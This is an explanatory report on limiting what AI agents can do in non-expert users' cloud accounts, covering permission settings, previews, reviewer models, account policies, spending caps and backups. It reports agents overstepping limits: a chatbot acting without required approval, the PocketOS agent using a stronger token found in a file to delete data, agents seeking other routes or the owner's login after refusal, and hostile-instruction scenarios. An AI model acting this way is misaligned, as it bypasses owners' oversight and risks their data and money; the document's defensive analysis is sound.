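In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions. They then tried five commercial products: Claude's chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. For each system, they looked at how a user states what the agent may do and how the system turns this into rules and enforces them.

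The researchers tested the commercial products, which did not include Claude in Chrome, in May and June 2026. They started with a new account, granted a few permissions and gave the agent tasks such as drafting an email. They repeated the tasks under each setting, then withdrew the permissions and checked whether the agent had lost them.

Three aims recurred in the proposals: asking little of the user, for example by letting her write rules in ordinary language; defining the rules precisely; and enforcing them deterministically, so that the same action always gets the same answer. None of the 21 systems achieved all three. A non-expert could use the systems that accept ordinary language, but if a model translates her sentence into rules, she can't check the translation.

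The commercial products mostly gave users a choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that they could hardly see or control. Even a setting that required approval didn't always work. The researchers set Claude's chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a clinic owner might choose the same setting for something more serious and believe that nothing could happen without her approval.

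Withdrawing access could also be difficult. Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, she couldn't revoke that permission within the app, and an old session kept it if she reopened the session. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers found no way to set permissions for the remote browser. The companies don't publish how their products work internally, and they change the products often, so some of these findings may already be out of date. The researchers also didn't test how well ordinary users understood the settings.

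### The agent instructs and the user clicks

A user can have an agent tell her what to click instead of giving it access to the console. *Your Own Credentials*, a guide for people who want to connect an agent to their own Google data, works this way. The user pastes a prompt into her agent, which reads the guide. The guide tells the agent to give her one browser step at a time and wait until she confirms that it is done, rather than do the steps itself.

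For the clinic's bucket, the agent would tell the owner to open the permissions page, choose "Add principal" and enter "allUsers". She would see the console's warning about public access before saving. Guided clicking also keeps her login from the agent, so it can't search for a more powerful token or delete a database on its own. If a web page gives the agent malicious instructions, it can't carry them out in the console unless she makes the clicks.

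Guided clicking takes up the user's time, and the agent may describe buttons that Google has since moved. More seriously, she still does whatever the agent tells her. If the agent writes, "You'll see a warning, which is normal, so click Allow," the warning loses most of its value. *Your Own Credentials* tells the agent to have the user enable a list of services in one batch, since she can click through them quickly. So guided clicking protects her well from actions nobody mentioned, but poorly from bad advice.

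A user who cannot check cloud settings herself can reduce the risk of a harmful change by telling the agent to explain every warning before she clicks, or by treating an unexpected warning as a reason to stop. She can understand Google's warning about public access, unlike most of the console.

### A preview in plain language

A preview describes what will happen if the user approves. For the bucket, it could read, "Anyone on the internet will be able to read these photos without logging in." The clinic owner needs no technical knowledge to reject that. But plain language isn't enough by itself. In Yan's experiment, the people who answered every prompt still let through two in five of the unrequested actions.

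The preview also has to be right, and much depends on who writes it.

| Who writes the preview | What it might say | Is it right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent, describing the purpose | "Patients will be able to open their photos." | True, but it leaves out everyone else |
| The agent, describing what it meant to do | "Only patients will be able to open their photos." | False |
| A program that reads the access rule | "Anyone on the internet will be able to read these photos." | True |

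A wrong preview may be worse than none, since the owner would approve the change with more confidence. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns that an agent's fluent explanation doesn't verify anything it did, and finds fixed checks strongest where the information has a clear structure. Access rules have such a structure. For example, "allUsers" always means everyone, so an ordinary program can turn the rule into a sentence without guessing. *Never the Number* (2026) goes further and proposes that a component that can make things up should be allowed to influence what the system suggests but never what it carries out.

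A preview generated by a program can still leave out something important. The rule on the bucket may be narrow while a role that covers the whole project gives other people access, so the preview would have to account for both. The rule also doesn't show that the photos are of patients' rashes and wounds, so a program can't get that information from it. Someone has to write and maintain a sentence for each of many settings. If every small change gets its own preview, the user may stop reading them.

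A system can also try a change and see what happens. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built one called Caper for coding agents:

1. Caper runs the agent's command in an isolated copy of the workspace, with no internet connection.
2. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and where it tried to connect.
3. A second model compares this record with the user's task.
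4. Caper keeps the result if the second model approves. Otherwise it restores the earlier copy and gives the agent the reason.

The team tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the tasks with Caper, compared with 35.3 to 94.1 percent with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked one of 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 percent with Caper and in at least 14.8 percent with the others. When the second model had only a prediction of the effects, harm still fell but false blocks didn't.

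This approach protects a user who can't judge the command, because she doesn't have to read anything. But Caper can undo only changes inside its own copy, and a real bucket is outside that copy. An agent could run a similar test in a new bucket that holds one harmless picture. It would apply the proposed rule, try to open the picture without logging in and report the result. The picture would open, so the owner would know about the problem before any patient's photo was exposed. A test bucket costs little, but it may not have all the same settings as the live one, so the agent should repeat the check after the real change.

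### A second reviewer

A second model can review the whole plan before the agent starts. To avoid the first gap, it needs to check what strangers will be able to do afterwards that they can't do now. This should reveal the problem, however badly the owner phrased her request. Checking whether the plan fits what she asked for, as Anthropic's classifier does, may miss the public bucket.

The review uses more of her subscription or adds a fee, and it will sometimes raise false alarms that she can't recognise as false. It can also fail because both models make the same mistake. If each misses a share m of bad plans, then

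share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r measures how strongly their mistakes go together, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. With a made-up miss rate of 20 percent, two models with unrelated mistakes would both miss 4 percent. At r = 0.5 they would miss 12 percent, and at r = 1 the second model would add nothing.

The two models could easily make the same mistake about the clinic's bucket. They may have learned from the same online guides, some of which get past an error by making a bucket public. If the plan is only "give the app access to storage", both may also assume that the agent will choose a narrow rule. Using models from two companies might make their mistakes less alike, but it wouldn't supply the details missing from the plan. The reviewer should see the exact settings and be told that the photos are medical. It should not see the first model's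 arguments that the plan is safe, for the same reason that Anthropic hides such arguments from its classifier.

A qualified person can ask the owner what she meant by "everyone", which neither model is likely to do. A person also takes responsibility. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of agents, points out that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and sanctioned, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the surrounding system assigns responsibility. If the clinic hires an outside consultant, the contract can assign it.

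The consultant costs money and may not be available on the day the uploads fail. Consultants also make mistakes, especially if they approve a short plan without seeing the rule the agent applies. *AM-Bench* treats a proposed change and an applied change as different results that a user should ask for by name. The clinic owner can therefore ask the agent to list the exact settings it proposes, without applying them, and send the list to the consultant. After the agent makes the changes, the consultant can compare the list with the account's actual settings.

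## Limits set in the cloud account

Limits set in the cloud account apply even when the model running the agent misreads the situation. If the agent's login lacks permission for a command, AWS or Google returns an error and nothing changes, whether the agent is careful, confused or hijacked by a web page. The checks built into an agent, by contrast, depend on the model's judgment. An instruction such as "never touch the live database" is only text that the model reads along with everything else, and the model can misapply it.

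The refusal protects the account only if the agent's login cannot change the limit and the agent cannot reach another login that can change it. At PocketOS, the second condition failed because the agent could open a file that contained a stronger token.

### A separate account and a narrow role

The simplest limit is to keep the agent away from anything valuable. A login for one cloud account or project has no rights in another unless somebody grants them, so InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own AWS account. The clinic owner could have a second Google Cloud project with a test copy of the booking app and invented patient records. An agent working there could delete the database or make the bucket public without harming anyone.

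This separation disappears if the agent works in the owner's signed-in browser, because her login gives access to both projects. She would have to create a second Google account, invite it to the test project only, and have the agent use that account in a separate browser profile. A non-expert could do that without help. But the separation doesn't protect her money if both projects charge the same card, and the new feature eventually has to go live.

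For that step, the agent needs a role in the live project. Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. On Google Cloud, the Storage Object User role on one bucket lets its holder read, add, replace and delete files there. Storage Admin on the same bucket also lets its holder decide who else can see them. A narrow role limits what a mistake can affect, but it doesn't prevent mistakes within its permissions, so an agent with Storage Object User can still delete every photo in the bucket.

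A role also isn't narrow if its holder can use it to get wider access, for example by creating a key for a more powerful identity. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes one defence, a policy that the customer can't change. In AWS's newest kind of account, it stops users from editing or deleting the roles that AWS manages.

### Tokens that expire

A stolen key may work for years, while a stolen token may work for minutes. Anthropic uses short-lived tokens in Claude Tag, its agent for the workplace chat program Slack, which is still in public beta. When Claude needs something from Google Cloud, the request goes through these steps:

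1. Anthropic issues a token that names the customer's organisation and the agent, meaning Claude in one Slack channel.
2. Google checks the token against a condition that the customer has written and exchanges it for a temporary Google credential.
3. A proxy, which sits between Claude's working environment and the internet, attaches the credential to each request. Claude's environment never holds it.
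4. By default, Anthropic blocks requests that would create new keys or tokens, even if the role allows them.

A hijacked Claude therefore has no Google key to send to an attacker. But the setup requires expertise, and one mistake is easy to miss. Google doesn't require the condition in step 2, and nothing checks that the customer has written it properly. Without that condition, the agents of every other Claude Tag customer can authenticate to the same identity pool, though what they can do there depends on the roles the customer has granted. Claude would still work normally, so a non-expert would see no sign of the problem.

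Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes a more general version called a credential broker. One part of the broker decides whether to grant each request but holds no credentials, and another part issues credentials only when the first has signed an approval. This split is meant to address the risk that a broker gathers all the credentials in one place for a thief. In Hartman's example, an agent asks to read performance figures from AWS and gets a token that allows only that and expires after 60 seconds. The broker would approve low-risk requests automatically, send moderate-risk ones to a person, and require immediate approval with a second login step for destructive changes. It would also plant fake credentials and cut off any agent that tried to use one.

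Hartman describes his own early draft of a standard and gives no test results. The top tier also brings back approval prompts, which a non-expert can't judge. A short token lifetime protects more against theft than against misuse. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 60-second token with permission to delete volumes would still have allowed it.

### A ban on large servers

On AWS, several accounts can form an organisation, with one of them, the management account, in charge of the rest. The person who runs the organisation can attach a service control policy, which sets the most that anyone in an account may do. This one refuses every server except two small types:

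```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "OnlySmallServers",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": ["ec2:RunInstances", "ec2:StartInstances"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
    "Condition": {
      "StringNotEquals": {
        "ec2:InstanceType": ["t4g.micro", "t4g.small"]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

- **Version** identifies the edition of AWS's policy language. It isn't the date of this policy.
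- **Statement** holds the rules, of which there is one here.
- **Sid** is a label for people to read.
- **Effect** makes the rule a ban, which overrides any role that would permit the action.
- **Action** names what the ban covers, which is launching a new server and starting a stopped one. Without the second, an agent could launch a small server, stop it, change its type and start it again as a large one.
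- **Resource** applies the ban to servers in any region. A launch also involves disks and network connections, which have no server type. If the rule covered those too, AWS would count them as "not small" and refuse every launch.
- **Condition** limits the ban to servers whose type is not on the list, so the two small types can still start.

Under this policy, AWS would have refused the five servers in the DN42 case but allowed the load balancers and Lambda functions, which the policy doesn't name. A thorough list of bans gets very long. The one AWS uses to stop new resources in a project nearing its spending limit names more than 100 actions. AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* describes the alternative, a policy that prohibits everything except what it names. This also blocks services AWS hasn't launched yet, but it makes more of an agent's tasks fail.

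The policy also allows any number of small servers. A quota, a ceiling on how much of something an account may use at once, can limit that number. Each of the two allowed types has two virtual processors, so a quota of four virtual processors permits two servers. At a made-up price of $0.02 an hour each, they would cost about $29 a month if they ran all the time, roughly a tenth of what the DN42 agent spent in an hour. Quotas don't exist for everything that costs money. A customer can also ask for a higher quota, so the agent shouldn't have permission to make that request.

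### Why one account isn't enough

AWS states that service control policies don't affect users or roles in an organisation's management account, an exception that matters a great deal to non-experts. In every other account, the policies apply even to the root user, the login that opened the account and otherwise has full control of it.

A clinic owner with a single AWS account therefore can't use the policy. If her account isn't in an organisation, she has nowhere to attach it. If she creates an organisation, her account becomes the management account, the only one the policy can't restrict. She could then attach the policy, see it listed in the console and think she was protected, but an agent using her login could still launch any server. She needs a second account for the agent, and the agent must never have the login to the management account.

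AWS also recommends testing a policy on a few accounts before applying it to a whole organisation, because a mistake can lock people out of services they need. This is good advice for an engineer, but the testing is another step that a non-expert could get wrong.

### Alerts when something appears

Some changes will pass all these limits, and the owner then has to find out about them. AWS records a server launch within minutes, according to InfoQ, so an alert on the launch arrives much sooner than a budget alert.

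In the earlier estimate at the DN42 rate, a customer who was asleep when the budget alert arrived lost about $9,000. If the alert arrived ten minutes after the launch, she would lose about $2,500, most of it while she slept. If she was awake and acted within the hour, she would lose about $320.

The clinic owner also has to understand the alert. She would understand "a new server costing $60 a day has started" but not "RunInstances". Even a clear alert doesn't prevent anything by itself. AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick* makes the same point about logging, and adds that customers have to set up near-real-time notices themselves.

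Cloudflare now turns on a $10 budget alert for eligible pay-as-you-go accounts that have none, according to *Budget alerts now on by default for Pay-as-you-go accounts* (2026). The alert arrives the day after spending passes $10, and Cloudflare doesn't stop the usage.

### Hard spending caps

A hard spending cap is a limit at which the provider stops the service or refuses further charges. Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that caps should be on unless the customer ticks a box to remove them, because agents have made it so easy to start things that cost money. He expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000, despite the objection that they don't want their apps to fail over a budget.

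AWS and Google introduced caps in 2026, but their caps work quite differently. The details come from the AWS documentation and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

| | AWS spend limit | Google Cloud spend cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can use it | Customers on a paid plan who have AWS's new kind of account | Customers who buy directly from Google |
| What one cap covers | A whole project | One service in one project |
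| Which services | Everything in the project | The Gemini API, Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions |
| Lowest amount | $20 a month, or more if AWS expects higher spending | The customer chooses |
| What happens at the cap | AWS stops all the project's resources | Google refuses new requests to that service |
| What still costs money | Taxes | Requests already running, overruns before the cap takes effect, and storage and servers |
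| How it ends | The owner raises the limit | Google lifts the cap at the start of the next month, or the owner lifts it sooner |

InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that Google's cap is now generally available. The cap covers the services behind some of the worst bills, including Gemini, so it would limit what a thief could spend with a stolen Gemini key. Google enforces it using estimated costs, which arrive faster than billing data but not instantly. If enforcement took a hypothetical ten minutes, the thief in the Vite case would still have spent about $1,500 after passing the cap. The cap doesn't cover the clinic's photo storage or a database that charges by the hour.

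AWS's limit covers much more, but Help Net Security's *AWS's new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026) reports that it is being released gradually and only to new customers. AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay in a month before tax. But to restart a stopped project, she has to set a new limit that covers her spending so far plus any usage AWS hadn't charged for, so she may have to pay for an overrun to get her app back.

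Customers can also have AWS stop new resources from launching about seven days before it expects a project to reach the limit, and pause whatever costs the most about four days before. These controls rely on a forecast, which gives little warning of a sudden burst. At the DN42 rate, spending passes $20 in less than five minutes. "Pause" can be misleading, because for one of the costliest servers it means that AWS copies the disks and then permanently removes the server. Somebody then has to build a new one from the copies.

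A spending cap limits the bill by pausing the app. If unusually heavy use pushed the clinic's booking app to its cap, patients would be unable to book. An attacker could cause the same outage by flooding the app with requests. On AWS, if the owner does nothing for 90 days after the pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

For experiments, a plan that can't charge her at all is safer. Vogel, who works for AWS, writes in *You Deleted Everything and AWS Is Still Charging You* that an account on AWS's free plan closes when the credits run out or after six months, whichever comes first, and that the customer can't receive a bill, while the paid plan can charge beyond the credits. Aleinikov (2026), in *AWS Free Tier vs Google Cloud vs Azure*, lists starting credits of up to $200 over six months on AWS, $300 for 90 days on Google Cloud and $200 for 30 days on Microsoft Azure. Azure has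 traditionally set a spending limit equal to its credit, but hasn't offered that limit on pay-as-you-go accounts. An Azure customer should check the current terms before relying on it.

None of these plans suits an app that patients use, because the account closes or the credit runs out just as the app becomes established.

### Soft delete and backups out of reach

If a harmful deletion gets past every limit, soft delete can still let the owner undo it. Google Cloud Storage keeps deleted files for seven days by default, and after the PocketOS incident Railway added a 48-hour window for undoing deletions made through its programming interface. Recovery works only if the owner notices in time and the agent has no permission to shorten the period or turn soft delete off.

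Similarly, when a customer sets up a rule to clear out unused disks, AWS copies each disk before deleting it. But as Vogel describes, a student who deletes a database may accept AWS's offer of a final copy without noticing, and then pay for it every month. The clinic owner would want such a copy if an agent made a mistake, so the agent shouldn't be able to delete it, even when she asks it to remove everything that costs money.

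The last protection is a backup that the agent can't reach, ideally in a separate account with a different login. On Google Cloud, the Storage Object Creator role lets a program add files to a bucket but not read, replace or delete them. A program in the live project could use this role to send copies to a backup project every night. An agent that took full control of the live project still couldn't delete those copies.

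Restoring from a nightly backup loses any changes made since the last copy. If the clinic's backup runs at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the clinic loses 15 hours of bookings. If the agent corrupts records without anyone noticing, later backups will contain the corrupted records, so the clinic needs to keep older backups too. Somebody should also try restoring a backup before an emergency. Backups and soft delete don't help once strangers have seen patients' photos, and each backup is another copy of those photos to protect.

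### Who sets the limits

A user who can't judge a cloud setting can't set up most of these limits. AWS offers an open-source tool, Budget Controls for AWS, designed for new customers with no experience, but the user would have to install it first.

A user who cannot check cloud settings could ask the agent to set a spend limit, but the agent would then be using a login that can also undo the change. The owner of an AWS project can raise or remove a spend limit at any time, with immediate effect. On AWS's free plan, the equivalent step is upgrading to the paid plan. One Reddit user, quoted by InfoQ (2025), advised companies to restrict the permission for that upgrade to avoid unwanted charges.

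An agent could remove a cap while trying to help. Suppose Google's cap has stopped the clinic's app, and the owner writes, "The booking page is down, please fix it." The agent lifts the cap, and the page works again. The cap then won't trigger for the rest of the month unless somebody raises its amount. Moving the project to another billing account would also restart the app, because Google deletes a project's caps when the project is moved.

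The agent can safely help with the setup if it then loses the powerful login and continues with a weaker one. The owner can test the result without understanding the settings. She asks the agent to do something harmless that it shouldn't be able to do, such as deleting an empty bucket in the backup project, and checks that Google blocks the attempt. This shows that one limit works, but others may still be missing.

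There are four ways to have somebody else set the limits.

| Answer | Who sets the limits | Can the agent remove them? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe provider defaults | The provider, for every customer | Only those that the owner may change | The provider doesn't know what the data is |
| Ready-made restricted account | An organisation that lends out accounts | No, if the agent has only the account's own login | Few small businesses can get one |
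| One-time setup by a qualified person | A consultant or employee | No, if the agent never gets the administrator's login | It costs money and goes out of date |
| Managed hosting service | The hosting company | Mostly not, because customers can't reach the settings | The customer still decides who sees the data |

Defaults reach the most people because a customer gets them without doing anything. AWS's new accounts are the best example. According to AWS's *Sign up for Amazon (new)*, each project contains its own account, and a customer's projects together form an organisation. This gives her the structure needed for the policies, which AWS writes and she can't change.

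These limits still leave gaps. One fixed policy stops AWS users in other organisations from reading a project's storage, but it applies only to requests that carry an AWS identity. A stranger who opens a public link has no AWS identity, so this policy wouldn't keep the photos private. Help Net Security also notes that agents automatically set up access between services in these accounts. The agent that writes the clinic's app would decide what the app can reach, and Help Net Security advises whoever reviews the account later to check those permissions.

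The British government's NDX:Try programme lends out ready-made trial accounts on AWS. NDX:Try's *Service Control Policies* (2026) lists 19 policies, including restrictions on costs for accounts in use. Accounts waiting for a user or in quarantine can't be changed. A professional body could offer clinics something similar, but a trial account isn't suitable for storing patient data permanently.

A managed hosting service removes many decisions, such as choosing a server size or opening a port, but someone still has to decide who may read which record. Even on Lovable, one of the simplest hosting services, that setting was wrong in a tenth of the projects Palmer scanned.

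The one-time setup is the best of the four options for an app with real patients, because only someone who knows what the photos are can choose suitable limits. A free plan is enough for an experiment with invented data.

### The clinic task in a restricted account

Suppose a consultant prepares the clinic's Google Cloud account. The agent gets its own Google account, which can deploy new versions of the app and manage the live database and the photo bucket, including the bucket's access rule, because new features sometimes require changing it. Only the owner's login controls billing and project-wide roles. The consultant sets a low quota for servers, puts spending caps on Cloud Run and Gemini, and schedules nightly copies of the database and photos to a backup project that the agent can't open.

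| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the app the Editor role | Blocked | The agent can't change project-wide roles |
| Start five large servers | Blocked | They exceed the quota |
| Move the project to another billing account | Blocked | Only the owner controls billing |
| Delete the live database | Reversible | The consultant can restore last night's copy, without that day's bookings |
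| Delete the patients' photos | Reversible | Soft delete or the nightly copy brings most of them back |
| Publish a Gemini key | Partly contained | A thief can spend up to the cap, plus whatever gets through before it takes effect |
| Leave a small, unneeded server running | Allowed | It fits within the quota |
| Let everyone on the internet read the photos | Allowed | The agent may manage the bucket's access rule |
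| Let one patient open another's photos in the app | Allowed | The mistake is in the app's code |

The account limits work well against large bills and deletions but poorly against exposed photos. The consultant could remove the agent's permission to change access rules, or turn on Google's public access prevention setting, which blocks any rule that opens a bucket to everyone. But an agent that manages the bucket may be able to turn that setting off. The consultant can only lock it by enforcing it from an organisation above the project, and an ordinary Gmail account doesn't have one.

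Even with a locked bucket, the app can still expose the photos, because it must be able to read them and the agent writes the app. If the agent makes a page that shows any photo to any visitor, the requests to Google still come from the app's own identity, which is allowed to read the bucket, so no role, quota or cap distinguishes them from normal use. The owner's check in a private browser window and with a second test patient would reveal the problem.

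### Failed tasks and evidence from tests

These limits will also stop changes the owner wants. If she asks for a map on the booking page or reminders by text message, the agent may not have permission to turn on the service it needs, and she'll have to wait for the consultant. Each exception the consultant adds makes the next task easier but also loosens the limits a little.

An agent that is refused permission may look for another route, as agents did in the experiments by Jha and colleagues, or ask the owner to log in with her own account "just for this step". If she agrees, the limits on the agent's account no longer apply. Although she can't judge the step, she can recognise a request for a different login and treat it as a reason to call the consultant.

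Few experiments have tested how agents behave under such limits. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 five tools, including one for typed commands and one for running automated jobs. The agent went through each of four risky scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with it, for 80 runs in total.

| Scenario | Unsafe runs without protection | Protection tested |
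| --- | --- | --- |
| Using typed commands when simpler file tools would do | 40% | A list of permitted tools |
| Following hostile instructions in a project file | 90% | Filtering the file's contents |
| Reading secrets left in the agent's environment | 100% | Removing the secrets |
| Running a job that sends secrets out | 100% | Checking the job against a policy |

Goel reports that the protections substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. With ten runs per scenario, the true value behind the 40 percent figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. Goel also built the scenarios to bring out these risks. Two of the protections resemble limits in a cloud account. Restricting the agent to permitted tools is like giving it a narrow role, and removing secrets keeps it from reaching logins with more access. But the experiment didn't use a real cloud account, quotas or spending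 caps.

Goel also rates the trade-offs by judgement. Tokens with narrow permissions score medium-high on security and medium on how independently the agent can work, while human approval scores high on security and low on independence. The approval score applies only if the reviewer can judge the request. No public test appears to have measured how many ordinary tasks fail when a non-expert's agent works in a restricted cloud account, or how often the owner then gives the agent her own login.
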